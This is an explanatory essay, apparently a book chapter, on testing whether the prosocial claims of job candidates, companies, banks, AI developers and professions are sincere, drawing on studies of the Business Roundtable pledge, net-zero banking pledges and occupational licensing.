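One candidate, Nina, speaks beautifully about clean water. She once turned down a paid summer placement to volunteer at a water charity, and the charity confirms that she kept taking samples after most other volunteers had gone home. Another, Tom, speaks in a monotone and asks about the pension. At his former bottling plant, he reported a failed test, although his supervisor had suggested repeating it until it passed. His report stopped a shipment and cost his shift its monthly bonus. The date and result match the plant's log.

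The interviewer would choose Nina on displayed passion alone, but the candidates' answers make the choice much closer. Nina gave up more money and has shown she will do dull work, while Tom has shown he will report a result his employer doesn't want. Tom may have been protecting himself, so the interviewer should still ask him how likely it was that someone would have found out if he had kept quiet. If he says it was unlikely, he has the better evidence for this part of the job, whatever he feels about clean water.

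Nina could work unpaid because her parents paid her rent. Suppose the interviewer also meets Sam, who has never done unpaid work. The interviewer's conclusion should depend on whether Sam could have afforded to do any. The figures below are invented.

| | Could afford unpaid work | Could not afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Share who did it, among people who care a lot about clean water | 60% | 5% |
| Share who did it, among people who care little | 30% | 2% |
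| Likelihood ratio if the applicant did it | 2 | 2.5 |
| Likelihood ratio if the applicant did not | 0.57 | 0.97 |

Suppose the interviewer starts at even odds that Sam cares a lot. His lack of unpaid work should lower her estimate to 36 percent if he could have afforded to do it, but only to 49 percent if he couldn't. An interviewer who marks down everyone without such experience is partly selecting for applicants whose parents have money. She can hardly ask applicants what their parents earn, so it is probably better to give unpaid work no more credit than paid work, and to ask what choices people made in whatever jobs they had.

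Questions about past choices also disadvantage people who have had few chances to make such choices, such as school leavers and people who have spent years caring for relatives. Someone who reported a bad result may have lost their job over it and have no one to give them a good reference. The interviewer can accept examples from outside work and pay all the candidates to do a short trial task. For example, she could give them a set of results with one failed sample and a note from a head teacher asking for a quick all-clear. But candidates who know they are being tested will mostly do the right thing, so the trial shows more about competence than about character.

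She should also put the salary and pension in the advertisement, so Tom doesn't have to ask. Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa recommend giving candidates this information early and keeping talk about motives to a minimum. They suspect motivation purity bias most harms people who are short of money or time, although they haven't tested this.

Investors can also change their questions. Lucas and colleagues suggest asking founders about setbacks they have overcome and personal risks they have taken for the business. A founder who invests $20,000 of her $25,000 savings has taken a bigger personal risk than a millionaire who invests $200,000, and one who keeps a day job because she has children to feed may be as committed as either. But all three might be motivated only by the hope of getting rich. An investor who wants to know whether a founder puts providing clean water ahead of profit should ask when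 she last turned down money for the sake of that goal.

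## Checking company pledges against company conduct

Large companies have long records to check, while founders and job applicants often don't. Regulators publish the fines they impose, banks report their loans to central banks, and companies put their own rules in writing. Researchers can use these records to compare a company's conduct before and after a pledge, and to compare it with the conduct of similar companies that made no pledge.

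### The Business Roundtable statement

From 1997, Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, held that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. On 19 August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation, in which they declared "a fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders". A company's stakeholders are the people it affects, including customers, employees, suppliers, local communities and shareholders.

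The signatories might have meant that they already treated all these people well. If so, their records before 2019 should have been better than those of similar companies. Or they might have been promising to do better, in which case their records should have improved afterwards.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, looked for both. They compared 141 publicly traded signatories with 3,961 other public companies. Because the signatories were among the largest companies in their industries, they gave more weight to companies that resembled the signatories in size, profitability, debt and similar respects. They looked up penalties of more than $5,000 from over 50 federal agencies in 2018 and 2020, the years before and after the statement.

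| Measure | Signatories compared with similar companies | Relative improvement after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of federal law | 21.2 percentage points more likely | None found |
| Labour violation | 14.3 points more likely | None found |
| Environmental violation | 10.8 points more likely | None found |
| Carbon emissions per dollar of revenue, from operations and purchased energy | Higher | None found |
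| Spending on federal lobbying | 4.4 times as much | No reduction found |
| Chief executive's pay, independence of the board | No clear difference | None found |

About 54 percent of the companies in the weighted sample had at least one violation in a given year. A gap of 21.2 points therefore means that roughly 65 percent of signatories had a violation, compared with 44 percent of the other companies.

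Violations are an imperfect measure of how a company treats people. A company with 500 factories has more chances to break a rule than one with five, and is probably inspected more often. Raghunandan and Rajgopal matched companies on market value, and report similar results when matching on assets or number of employees, but they didn't match on number of workplaces. Many of the violations may also have been minor. The median fine for breaking workplace safety rules is under $10,000, although the researchers note that the law keeps fines low even when the harm is serious. They found no clear difference in major settlements over wages or discrimination.

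The lobbying figure is also less damning than it looks. The gap is much smaller among companies that do some lobbying, and Business Roundtable exists partly to influence public policy, so its members were always likely to lobby a lot.

These objections matter less for the finding that signatories didn't improve, because a company usually has about as many factories a year after signing as it had a year before. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, but the result was the same when the comparison covered two years on each side of the statement. Large companies may need longer than that to change, so the study can't rule out later improvement.

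Another 59 companies had signed by November 2022, after seeing how the public reacted to the first group. Raghunandan and Rajgopal could test 40 of them and found that their records were no different from those of similar companies. They suggest that the original signatories had stronger reasons to sign, perhaps including a wish to draw attention away from their records. But 40 companies are too few to establish much, and the researchers could not test that explanation.

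### What the signatories put in their own rules

In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examined company documents rather than conduct. They collected over 600 documents from 128 public companies that had signed the statement, covering the two years after it. They reasoned that if the signatories had really changed their purpose, the companies would have told their directors.

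Companies use governance guidelines to tell directors what to aim for. Most signatories of the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement that later updated their guidelines kept wording that put shareholders first. Apple, for example, updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about serving shareholders' long-term interests. A separate review of 27 companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's board found that 14 had guidelines that explicitly put shareholders first, and seven told directors to consider other stakeholders as a way of serving shareholders. Only two, Cummins and International Paper, had wording that could put stakeholders on the same level as shareholders, and both had it before 2019.

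Shareholders at 26 signatory companies submitted proposals on implementing the statement. All 26 companies opposed them, and most said that signing required no changes. Only one of the 128 companies mentioned stakeholders in a relevant way in its bylaws. The companies paid directors partly in shares, which rewards them for a higher share price, and none tied directors' pay to how employees or customers fared. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the statement was "mostly for show".

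According to Colvin's *America's top CEOs didn't live up to their promises in Business Roundtable letter* (2021), a Business Roundtable spokeswoman called the idea that the statement required new bylaws or guidelines "deeply flawed". She said the signatories believed that a business can't reward its shareholders for long without investing in the other people it depends on, and that existing company law already allows for this.

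Unchanged bylaws and guidelines are weak evidence that a company that signed the pledge treats its employees badly. A company can raise wages without amending its bylaws, and lawyers who draft guidelines may be thinking more about lawsuits than about how managers treat staff. Nearly 70 percent of the public American companies that signed are also incorporated in Delaware, where the courts expect directors to serve shareholders.

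But her defence also makes the statement much less impressive. In 2019, Business Roundtable announced that it "moves away from shareholder primacy", the principle that managers should ultimately run a company for its shareholders. If the signatories meant only that looking after employees and customers is profitable in the long run, they were describing a business strategy, and a chief executive who cared only about profit could have signed the statement sincerely. Many readers probably thought the announcement expressed a prosocial motive.

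Some signatories said they had nothing to change because they already behaved as the statement described. Citigroup told shareholders that the statement "memorializes the Company's current practices and policies", and Colvin quotes a similar reply from BlackRock, the investment manager. If this were true of most signatories, they should have had better records than similar companies before 2019. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that their records were worse, but this finding is about the group, and either company may have been an exception.

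Raghunandan and Rajgopal also cite Bebchuk and Tallarita, who found that hardly any of the chief executives had asked their boards for approval before signing. This suggests that the executives didn't expect the statement to change their companies' strategy. They may still have believed it, since someone who thought the company already lived up to the statement would have seen no reason to ask.

### The case for the signatories

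In *One Year Later* (2020), Business Roundtable argued that its members had kept their word during the pandemic. It reported more than $863 million in donations to pandemic relief and more than $2.26 billion in commitments to racial equity. It also described companies that had raised wages, paid bonuses to frontline workers and promised not to cut off the power of customers who couldn't pay.

The donations average less than $5 million for each of the 181 companies, not counting the higher wages and other help. The larger problem is that the association described only its own members, and many other companies may have done the same in an emergency. Some of what the members did, such as paying bonuses to keep scarce workers, would also have been in a company's interest without the statement.

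Dammann and Lawrence (2024) argue more persuasively in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* that signing was a costly signal, though they agree that the signatories did not abandon shareholder primacy. A chief executive who signs and then mistreats employees risks public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. The risk is greater for those who never meant to honour the statement, because they are more likely to break it.

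To test this, they used scores from Refinitiv, a data company that rates firms on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. In 2019, after adjustments for size and finances, signatories scored higher than other public companies on human rights, treatment of workers, community, emissions, environmental innovation and use of resources. There was no clear difference on responsibility towards customers. The pattern was the same in 2021. Between those years, signatories improved more than other companies on the workforce and community scores but not on the other five, and the workforce result did not hold up well in further checks.

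Companies with more labour violations had better workforce scores, and Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher overall scores from Refinitiv. They explain this with their earlier research, which suggests that ESG scores reflect how much a company discloses about its conduct more than how good the conduct is. A factory owner who publishes a long safety report could then outscore one who publishes little but injures fewer people.

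Dammann and Lawrence say this dispute is irrelevant to their argument, because many investors care about the scores and can use a signature to predict them. That answer is reasonable for an investor who wants to own highly rated companies, but a job applicant who wants to work in a safe factory would learn more from the violations.

Their other test used withdrawals from Russia instead of ratings. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signatories were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely than other companies to withdraw. The researchers treat withdrawal as a sign of respect for human dignity, which the statement mentions. But their comparison covered more than 4,000 companies and did not adjust for whether a company had any business in Russia. Large multinationals were probably more likely both to sign the statement and to do business in Russia. Managers who cared only about profit also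 had reasons to leave, such as sanctions and angry customers.

So a signature helped predict which companies would have high ratings, but there is little evidence that signing led companies to treat anyone better. Someone deciding whether to trust one of these companies should look at its record of violations and give the signature very little weight.

### Banks' promises to reach net zero

The UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance asked its members for a more specific pledge. They promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner. Within 18 months of joining, each bank had to name the sectors it would focus on, and most chose power generation, oil and gas, or transport. By 2023 the alliance had 138 members in 44 countries, with over 40 percent of the world's banking assets.

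*Business as usual*, by Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, used the European Central Bank's loan records to check what members did. The records covered 331 banking groups, 34 of which had joined. After joining, these banks cut lending to the sectors they had targeted by about 20 percent, and by 13 percent relative to their lending to other sectors. A member could truthfully have put either figure in a progress report.

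Neither figure shows that joining made a difference. Power and oil companies might have been borrowing less from every bank, for example because technology or government policy was changing. To find out, the researchers compared members with banks that had made no such promise. The table illustrates this comparison with invented figures, except for the members' 20 percent cut and the 13-point gap.

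| | Lending to targeted sectors | Lending to other sectors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that joined | −20% | −7% | −13 points |
| Banks that did not join | −17% | −4% | −13 points |

In this example, members and non-members moved away from the targeted sectors to the same extent, so the promise explains none of the shift. Subtracting each bank's lending to other sectors accounts for banks that were growing or shrinking overall. Subtracting the non-members' gap from the members' gap then accounts for changes in the targeted sectors that affected every bank.

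With the real data, Sastry and colleagues found no sign that members had moved away from the targeted sectors more than non-members had. They could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that joining led banks to cut lending to those sectors by more than 2.6 percent, which is about an eighth of the 20 percent cut. For mining, which includes coal, oil and gas, they could rule out a cut of more than 4 percent.

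Banks can also keep lending to polluting companies and press them to change. These companies may need loans to pollute less, as when a steelmaker builds a cleaner furnace. But companies that borrowed from members were no more likely than others to set targets for cutting emissions. Another version of the study, *Business as Usual* (2024), adds that these companies didn't significantly reduce their verified emissions, and that members expanded their financing of renewable power no faster than other banks.

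Joining did bring the banks one clear benefit, a rise of about 0.6 points out of 10 in their ESG ratings. They got credit for the pledge without doing what was needed to keep it, but this doesn't show that they joined for the sake of the rating.

Rachedi (2025), an economist who discussed the study at a conference in Madrid, called its result "an unfortunate truth" but raised several objections. Members were about ten times larger than other banks, and events since 2018, especially in 2020, may have affected large and small banks differently. The banks also joined at different times, which can bias the study's statistical method. Finally, non-members may have been cutting their lending to polluters too, without publicly promising to. The promise would then still have made no difference, but this wouldn't mean that nobody cared about emissions.

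He also asked why some banks didn't join if joining raised ratings and cost nothing. Perhaps smaller banks, many of them without an ESG rating, had less to gain.

Timing is another reason for caution, because the lending data ended in 2022 and most of the banks had joined only in 2021. Emil Verner, one of the researchers, pointed out in MIT Sloan's *Banks are making climate commitments, but are they actually making a difference?* (2024) that the first targets were still several years away and that banks can change their lending quickly. In this study, a bank that planned to make most of its cuts in 2028 would have looked the same as one that never planned to make any.

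Other research on banks' promises gives mixed results. Sastry and colleagues cite studies in which banks with climate targets did reduce their lending to large polluters. Most of those studies looked at syndicated loans, which several banks make together. These loans make up only about 15 percent of the lending in the European data. The more recent *Project financing in vanishing forests* (2026) looks at loans for single projects in places where nature is at risk. It found that lenders can and sometimes do charge for this risk, and that their own commitments on nature play a central part. Such promises may work better when a bank can see what its money will build and where. But the paper warns that a project facing a higher price may borrow from a bank that has made no commitment.

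### How the alliance closed

Membership became riskier after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024. Some US lawmakers alleged that belonging to the alliance broke antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. TerraDaily reports that six large US banks left, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, and that Canadian and Japanese banks followed. The alliance paused its activities in August 2025 and asked the remaining members to vote on its future. They voted in October to close it, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025), though banks can still use its guidance.

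The banks' departure from the alliance does not prove that their pledges were insincere. They joined when membership improved their ratings and left when it brought legal and political trouble, as banks that cared only about profit would have done. But banks that cared about the climate might also have left if their lawyers thought they would lose an antitrust case. Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (2025) argues that politics was only part of the reason, because fossil fuels were still profitable and the alliance had never made much business sense.

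The banks' conduct after they left is better evidence than their departure. Antitrust law might stop a bank from agreeing on targets with its competitors, but that is no reason to abandon its own. TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* reports that 36 of the largest banks met, on average, only 18 percent of its 77 detailed criteria for managing the move to net zero. Most of those that had updated their policies had weakened their disclosures on matters such as net-zero commitments and conditions for financing high-emission sectors. This made these banks harder to check, even if their lending had not changed.

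### The retreat from diversity commitments

The incentives for diversity commitments changed in a similar way. Such promises pleased many customers and employees in 2020, when Business Roundtable announced its members' pledges of $2.26 billion for racial equity, but by 2025 they could attract a federal investigation. That January, President Trump's Executive Order 14173 required federal contractors to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law, and directed government agencies to identify large companies and other organisations they might investigate. In 2025 and 2026, many companies cut back their diversity work or stopped talking about it.

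An observer should first find out whether a company dropped the programme or only the language. In January 2025, for example, the retailer Target renamed its supplier diversity team "supplier engagement" and ended its three-year diversity goals. The team could go on buying from the same businesses under its new name. Ending the goals was a bigger step because it removed a standard outsiders could have used to check the company's progress.

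| | Programme continues | Programme ends |
|---|---|---|
| Company still talks about diversity | It accepts the legal and political risk, or thinks the risk is small | It wants the credit without the cost |
| Company stops talking about it | It may be protecting the work from attack | It has given up the work, willingly or not |

The bottom left box is the easiest to misread. Reporters can see at once when a company deletes a web page about diversity, but not whether it still recruits at the same colleges or checks its pay for unfair gaps. A count of deleted phrases would overstate the retreat from diversity work and would also miss companies in the top right box, which keep the phrases but quietly cut the budget.

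If a company has ended a programme, the next step is to ask whether its managers feared legal trouble or had stopped caring about the programme's aim, if they ever did care. Suppose the filter company runs a mentoring scheme only for Black engineers, and its lawyers say the scheme could lose in court. Managers who still wanted to help these engineers could open the scheme to everyone and keep advertising it where Black engineers would hear about it. They could also keep checking whether the company pays people fairly, which no lawyer had objected to. If they end the scheme, the pay checks and the recruitment visits in the same week, the legal advice explains only why they ended the scheme.

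The timing of cuts and comparisons between companies also help. A legal threat is a poor explanation for cuts made before the threat existed, and a better one for cuts at a company that depends on federal contracts than at one that has none. Costco was among the companies that resisted. In January 2025, its board opposed a shareholder proposal for a report on the risks of its diversity policies, and more than 98 percent of the votes supported the board. A large retailer could therefore keep its policies, at least at first. But Target had different programmes and may have had different legal advice, so the comparison doesn't show that its managers cared less.

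Costco's decision to keep the policies does not prove that its directors were acting on principle. They argued that the policies helped the company attract and keep good employees, so they may have expected to gain by resisting. The decision was informative because they kept the policies even though doing so had become riskier.

### AI developers' pledges

AI developers have also revised promises that became harder to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the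 signatories objected that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Anthropic's reason may be correct. As with the filter company and the lead limit, one check is whether Anthropic supports strict rules that would also bind its competitors. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the American government, and the average score was a little over half. They could give credit only for what companies had disclosed, so a low score might mean that a company had broken its promises or had kept them in private.

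### Conduct and belief

The studies of the Roundtable and the banks measure whether companies that made a promise behaved differently from companies that didn't, but they can't show what anybody believed. Suppose three bankers signed the net-zero promise and then lent as they would have anyway. One thought lending to oil companies was the best way to make them cleaner. Another assumed colleagues were making the cuts and never checked. The third wanted a better rating and thought the promise was nonsense. Their loans would look the same in the European Central Bank's records, but only the third was plainly insincere.

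A difference in conduct wouldn't show whether the pledges were sincere either. If members had cut their lending to coal mines by 10 percent more than other banks, they might have done so because they were worried about the climate or because they expected the mines to go bankrupt. An average over 141 signatories or 34 banks also can't show whether any one of them was sincere.

To learn what the signers of a pledge believed, an investigator would need to know what they discussed before signing. Bankers who expected to keep the promise would probably have asked which loans they would have to refuse, how much income the bank would lose and who would tell the customers. Lawsuits sometimes reveal such discussions, as the OpenAI trial did.

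## Checking professions' claims to serve the public

A profession that says it serves the public often asks for a law as well as credit, while a company that signs a pledge usually asks only for credit. Suppose the people who install water filters in a city form an association and ask the state to license them, so that nobody could legally install a filter without two years of training. The association says, correctly, that badly fitted filters let lead through. Licensing would also mean that its members had fewer competitors and could charge more.

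A licence is government permission that a person must have to do a job. States also have milder options. Certification lets anyone do the work but reserves a job title for people who qualify, and registration only requires people to tell the state that they are doing the work.

### Two accounts of professions

Sociologists disagree about what professions are doing when they ask for such laws. Adams, in *Professional Self-Regulation and the Public Interest in Canada*, describes two main accounts. In the first, held by sociologists from Émile Durkheim to Eliot Freidson, professions help maintain order and standards in exchange for privileges. For example, the state lets doctors decide who may practise medicine, and in return they maintain standards that patients couldn't check. This can work even if professionals aren't selfless. Some supporters of this account describe professional associations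 as private interest groups, but think the law can encourage them to serve the public too.

The second account, which draws on Max Weber, is that professions use public-interest language to close off their market and keep income and status for existing members. On this view, groups with good connections win legal protection. The sociologist Andrew Abbott thought that professions' claims to fulfil social obligations mattered less than their claims to expertise, and were "merely paraded in the preambles to codes of professional ethics".

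Adams studied what Canadian legislators thought they were doing when they regulated professions. In the nineteenth century, they mostly saw no conflict between protecting the public and benefiting the profession. Ontario's 1868 law on dentists was meant to protect the public and to give dentists "certain privileges and protection". A supporter of British Columbia's 1886 Medical Act argued that patients tended to discover a doctor's incompetence only after the harm was done. He added that the bill was "not to create a monopoly", but he would probably have said this whether or not a monopoly was the aim.

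Since the 1960s, Canadian policymakers have come to define the public interest less as good service and more as efficiency, human rights and consumer choice. A profession that has kept high standards and high prices for a century may therefore have done what legislators originally expected of it and still look selfish to policymakers today.

### What would tell the accounts apart

The two accounts lead to different expectations about which jobs need a licence, when the law arrives and what it contains.

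| | If professions keep standards in exchange for privileges | If professions close off their market |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs need a licence | Those where mistakes do serious harm and customers can't judge the work | Those with well-organised practitioners |
| When the law arrives | When the harm becomes known | When competition increases |
| How strict it is | As strict as safety requires | Stricter than that, especially for newcomers |
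| What happens afterwards | The work gets better | Prices rise but the work doesn't improve |
| Rules that protect customers at members' expense | The profession often supports them | The profession usually resists them |

The last row describes a conflict case, so it is the best test of motive. If the installers' association wants two years of training for newcomers, a legislator could propose that existing installers take a practical test as well. Most American licensing laws exempt existing practitioners from at least some of the new requirements. This can be reasonable, since someone who has fitted filters for ten years may have learned as much as a course would teach. But someone with that experience should also be able to pass the test, so the association would need another reason to refuse it.

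### Doctors and gifts

The bargain between a profession and the state depends on professionals putting clients first when nobody can check. A patient can't tell whether a doctor chose a drug because it was the best one or because its manufacturer had given the doctor gifts. Many doctors still accept such gifts, and some say they deserve them after years of hard, badly paid training.

In *Because I'm Worth It*, Sah and Loewenstein tested whether reminding doctors of their sacrifices makes gifts seem more acceptable to them. In 2009, they surveyed 301 US resident physicians (doctors still in specialist training). They described the survey as being about quality of life and values, and randomly gave each resident one of three versions. The control group answered questions about gifts before anything else. The second group first answered questions about their working hours, sleep, pay and debts.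 The third group first answered those same questions, then said whether they agreed with a statement that some physicians think stagnant salaries and rising debt justify accepting gifts.

| What came before the questions about gifts | Residents | Found gifts acceptable | Average acceptability, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 21.7% | 2.86 |
| Questions about sacrifices | 120 | 47.5% | 3.13 |
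| Questions about sacrifices, then the justification | 121 | 60.3% | 3.44 |

Only 47.1 percent of the third group agreed with the justification, even though Sah and Loewenstein counted neutral answers as agreement. Yet this group was the most accepting of gifts. The reminders and the justification made the most difference to residents who rejected the justification, while those who agreed with it found gifts fairly acceptable whichever version they saw.

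A doctor's debts don't affect whether a gift will influence what she prescribes. If thinking about them makes the gift seem more acceptable, they are serving as an excuse, much as wet newspapers did for the woman who kept her extra change. The experiment suggests that an excuse can work even on people who say it is a bad one, so asking doctors why they accept gifts may not reveal what made the gifts seem acceptable.

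Residents in the third group may have been following their colleagues instead of excusing themselves. The statement they read began with "Some physicians believe", so they also learned from it that some of their colleagues approved of gifts. This wouldn't explain the second group's answers, because those residents had read only questions about their own lives.

The percentages make the change look larger than the averages do. The share of residents who found gifts acceptable nearly tripled, but the average rating rose by only about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. This is probably because many residents were close to the middle, so a small shift moved them across it. The control group's 21.7 percent is only 13 people.

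The survey asked residents about gifts but didn't offer them any. A resident who calls a free dinner acceptable might not go to one, and a resident who disapproves might go because everyone else is going. The study also didn't look at prescriptions, so it can't show that any patient got a worse drug. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare what doctors prescribed before and after receiving gifts with what similar doctors prescribed without receiving any.

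### Which jobs get licensed, and when

Research on licensing laws looks instead at the conduct of whole professions and legislatures. In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) collected state and federal laws on more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. Over that period, licensing spread from a few professions, such as medicine and law, to jobs that employ more than 20 percent of American workers.

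Some of their findings fit the first account. They scored occupations on how much harm a mistake could do, how complex the work was and how closely it involved other people. A job that scored one standard deviation higher on any of these was 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state in 2020. Riskier jobs also tended to be regulated earlier. But licensing later spread to jobs where the case for protecting customers was weaker. All 48 states in the study license barbers, whose work is less risky and less complex than average.

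Other findings fit the second account. Carollo and colleagues estimated how much competition native-born workers faced from new immigrants between 1870 and 1940. They based the estimate on where earlier immigrants from the same countries had settled and which jobs they did in other states, so that local conditions would not distort it. States were more likely to regulate an occupation when its workers faced more of this competition. The effect was modest at ordinary levels of immigration. One extra immigrant for every ten native-born workers over five years would have raised the chance of regulation by about one percentage point.

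Many early licensing laws required practitioners to speak English, perhaps because legislators sincerely worried that newcomers had trained abroad or couldn't talk to their customers. Those worries don't explain why many also required American citizenship, which has little to do with whether someone is a competent accountant.

Professional associations mattered more. Carollo and colleagues identified when practitioners in nine occupations, including nursing, dentistry and accounting, founded an association in each state. The chance that a state regulated an occupation rose by about 20 percentage points within five years of the association's founding. It showed no such rise in the years just before, which suggests the associations helped cause the increase.

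This shows that associations get laws passed, but not why they want them. Nurses horrified by untrained nursing would have needed an association as much as nurses who wanted higher pay. Civil engineers are an exception, because founding their associations had no visible effect. The American Society of Civil Engineers at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills in several states. So an association's influence depends on what its members want, and they don't always want a closed market.

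The link between risk and licensing is also weaker evidence of public spirit than it looks. Carollo and colleagues point out that customers will pay more for a dangerous service if a licence makes it safer. An association that cared only about its members' income would therefore push hardest for licences where customers benefit. In their mathematical model, such an association still wants stricter rules than would be best for everyone if its members can meet them more cheaply than others can.

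Wheelan, in *Politics or Public Interest*, tested whether occupations are licensed to protect the public or because practitioners want to keep competitors out. He compared 131 occupations in Illinois, 35 of which needed a licence in 1997. He used the cost of liability insurance to measure each occupation's danger to the public, and the size and budget of its state association to measure how well organised its members were. He also studied which states licensed respiratory therapists, who treat patients with breathing problems. He concluded that both studies supported the second explanation, which he called the political theory.

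Wheelan's use of insurance premiums to measure danger is imperfect, because premiums also depend on how often injured customers sue. The Illinois comparison also covers only a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether an association's wealth helped win the licence or came from it. Carollo and colleagues avoid this problem because they know which came first.

When the Virginia Board of Health Professions (1995) reviewed whether to license respiratory therapists, the state offered them only voluntary certification, so anyone could do the work as long as they didn't use the protected title. Supporters of a licence pointed out that the procedures and equipment were highly technical. That is a good reason to want trained therapists, but a legislator would still need to know whether untrained people were treating patients, and whether hospitals were already refusing to hire them.

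### Who asks for a licence

Some American states require an official "sunrise review" before legislators create a new licence. Reviewers ask whether the unlicensed work does harm and whether something milder than a licence would prevent it. For *Too Many Licenses* (2022), Sanchez, Pohl and Knepper collected 494 of these reviews from 15 states, covering 1985 to 2017.

Occupational associations started at least 83 percent of the reviews and consumer advocates only 4 percent. Reviewers declined to recommend a licence about 80 percent of the time, and in 54 percent of reviews they wanted no new regulation. The results were similar for health occupations. Legislators still created 84 of the 273 licences that reviewers hadn't recommended, on average eight years after the review.

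Sanchez and colleagues wrote their report for the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing and represents workers who challenge licensing laws in court. The institute's *Occupational Licensing* says that its Illinois clinic "wrote and passed" a state law on how legislators review licences. The institute's summaries deserve as much caution as a profession's. But government agencies wrote the reviews, and anyone can read them and check the count.

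The reviews are not a fair sample of all licences. States had licensed doctors, pharmacists and other obvious candidates long before 1985, so the proposals that came later were probably weaker. Arizona's reviewers recommended a licence in 61 percent of reviews and Colorado's in 8 percent, a gap that may be due as much to the reviewers as to the jobs.

Even if every association were sincere, most requests would still come from associations, because practitioners see bad work every week. A customer may hire an installer once in ten years and never learn that the filter was badly fitted.

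The Institute for Justice goes further, saying that these requests often "pay lip service to health and safety" and that reviewers may recognise a real wish to keep out competitors. A rejected proposal shows that the reviewers found the case weak, but people can sincerely believe in a weak case, especially one that would raise their own pay. The institute also argues, more carefully, that most proposals fail under scrutiny even if the people making them act in good faith, which is enough for a legislator who only has to decide how to vote.

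Its main example is a law that Georgia passed in 2016 to license lactation consultants, who help mothers breastfeed. State reviewers had advised against it in 2013. The law accepted only one of the available certifications and threatened to put more than 800 consultants out of work, including Mary Jackson, a client of the institute who had practised for decades. A lawsuit had put the law on hold when Sanchez and colleagues wrote.

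The association for consultants with the favoured certification had lobbied for the law. In 2014, it told members in a newsletter that its advocacy would help each of them "have a more prosperous career". Private records like this can reveal a motive, and this one shows the association knew licensing could make its members money. But the newsletter was explaining the benefits of membership, so it would naturally mention careers. An investigator would learn more from what the association's leaders said when they chose which certifications the law should accept. If they had evidence that consultants like Jackson harmed babies, they would probably have discussed it then.

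### Whether the public gets anything

If licensing improved the quality of work, professions would be delivering what they promised, whatever their motives, but the evidence that it does is mixed. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C*, a table of earlier research, includes one study that linked licensing midwives to fewer deaths among mothers and another that found no improvement in accountants' careers, a rough measure of their quality, when the training requirement rose. Miron (2026) argues in *Freeing Workers to Work* that existing evidence doesn't support the claim that licensing keeps out bad practitioners, but this is too sweeping if the midwifery result is right.

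Researchers also disagree about whether licensing restricts competition. Northwestern University's *New examination of occupational licensing contradicts decades of research* describes a study covering 30 years that found licensing neither limited competition nor raised wages. Most earlier research had found that licensing raised wages. Even if the new study is right, the professions may still have wanted to limit competition, since they could have tried and failed.

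American medicine shows how both accounts can fit one profession. Few people want to be treated by someone with no medical training. But Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) quotes figures showing that first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34 percent between 1980 and 2025, while the population over 64 grew by 140 percent. There were 2.3 applicants for each place in 2025. The post argues that regulation has both protected quality and kept doctors scarce. The figures are consistent with that, though they don't show who limited the places or why. A medical association that wanted only to protect patients could support more places at the same standard.

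### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976, the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the American government. He expected companies to oppose costly rules, but some were afraid he might get the rules removed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their competitors for a day.

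Suppose a journalist discovers that bootleggers are paying for the campaign to keep bars closed on Sundays. The bootleggers stand to gain from the law, but the Baptists who support it may still be sincere. The discovery also doesn't show that the law is bad, since a rule can make bootleggers rich and still reduce drinking. Dismissing the Baptists' claims because bootleggers profit is the same mistake as treating a company's profit as proof that its claim is false, except that here the profit goes to someone other than the people making the claim.

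The Baptists' sincerity doesn't prove that the law is good, either. If people buy their Sunday whiskey from bootleggers instead, the Baptists were sincere but mistaken. Their sincerity also isn't evidence of the bootleggers' motives. The bootleggers may repeat the Baptists' sermons in public because they have no attractive argument of their own. *Bootleggers & Baptists (2018)*, an article by an economist who worked under several American administrations, finds that the moral arguments that succeed can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. We can therefore expect a group with a stake in a rule to keep asking for the same rule but change its argument when the government changes.

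The two groups are easiest to tell apart when their aims conflict. Police raids on illegal liquor sellers, for example, should please Baptists but not bootleggers. A legislator considering the installers' licence can look for a proposal that would divide its supporters in the same way, such as a free public course in fitting filters, which would protect households from lead but also bring in more installers. Supporters who care mainly about lead have a reason to like the course, while those who want less competition have a reason to say it wouldn't be rigorous enough. If they do say so, the legislator should ask what the course leaves out, because they may be right.

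In a profession, the same person often has both the Baptist's moral motive and the bootlegger's financial one. Carollo and colleagues repeat a story, possibly invented, from a 1952 report on licensing. Representatives of a trade told a governor that a licence would protect the public from frauds and incompetents. He asked whether they were concerned about public safety or wanted a monopoly so they could raise prices. Their spokesman smiled and said they were interested in "a little of each".

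## Testing sincerity in court

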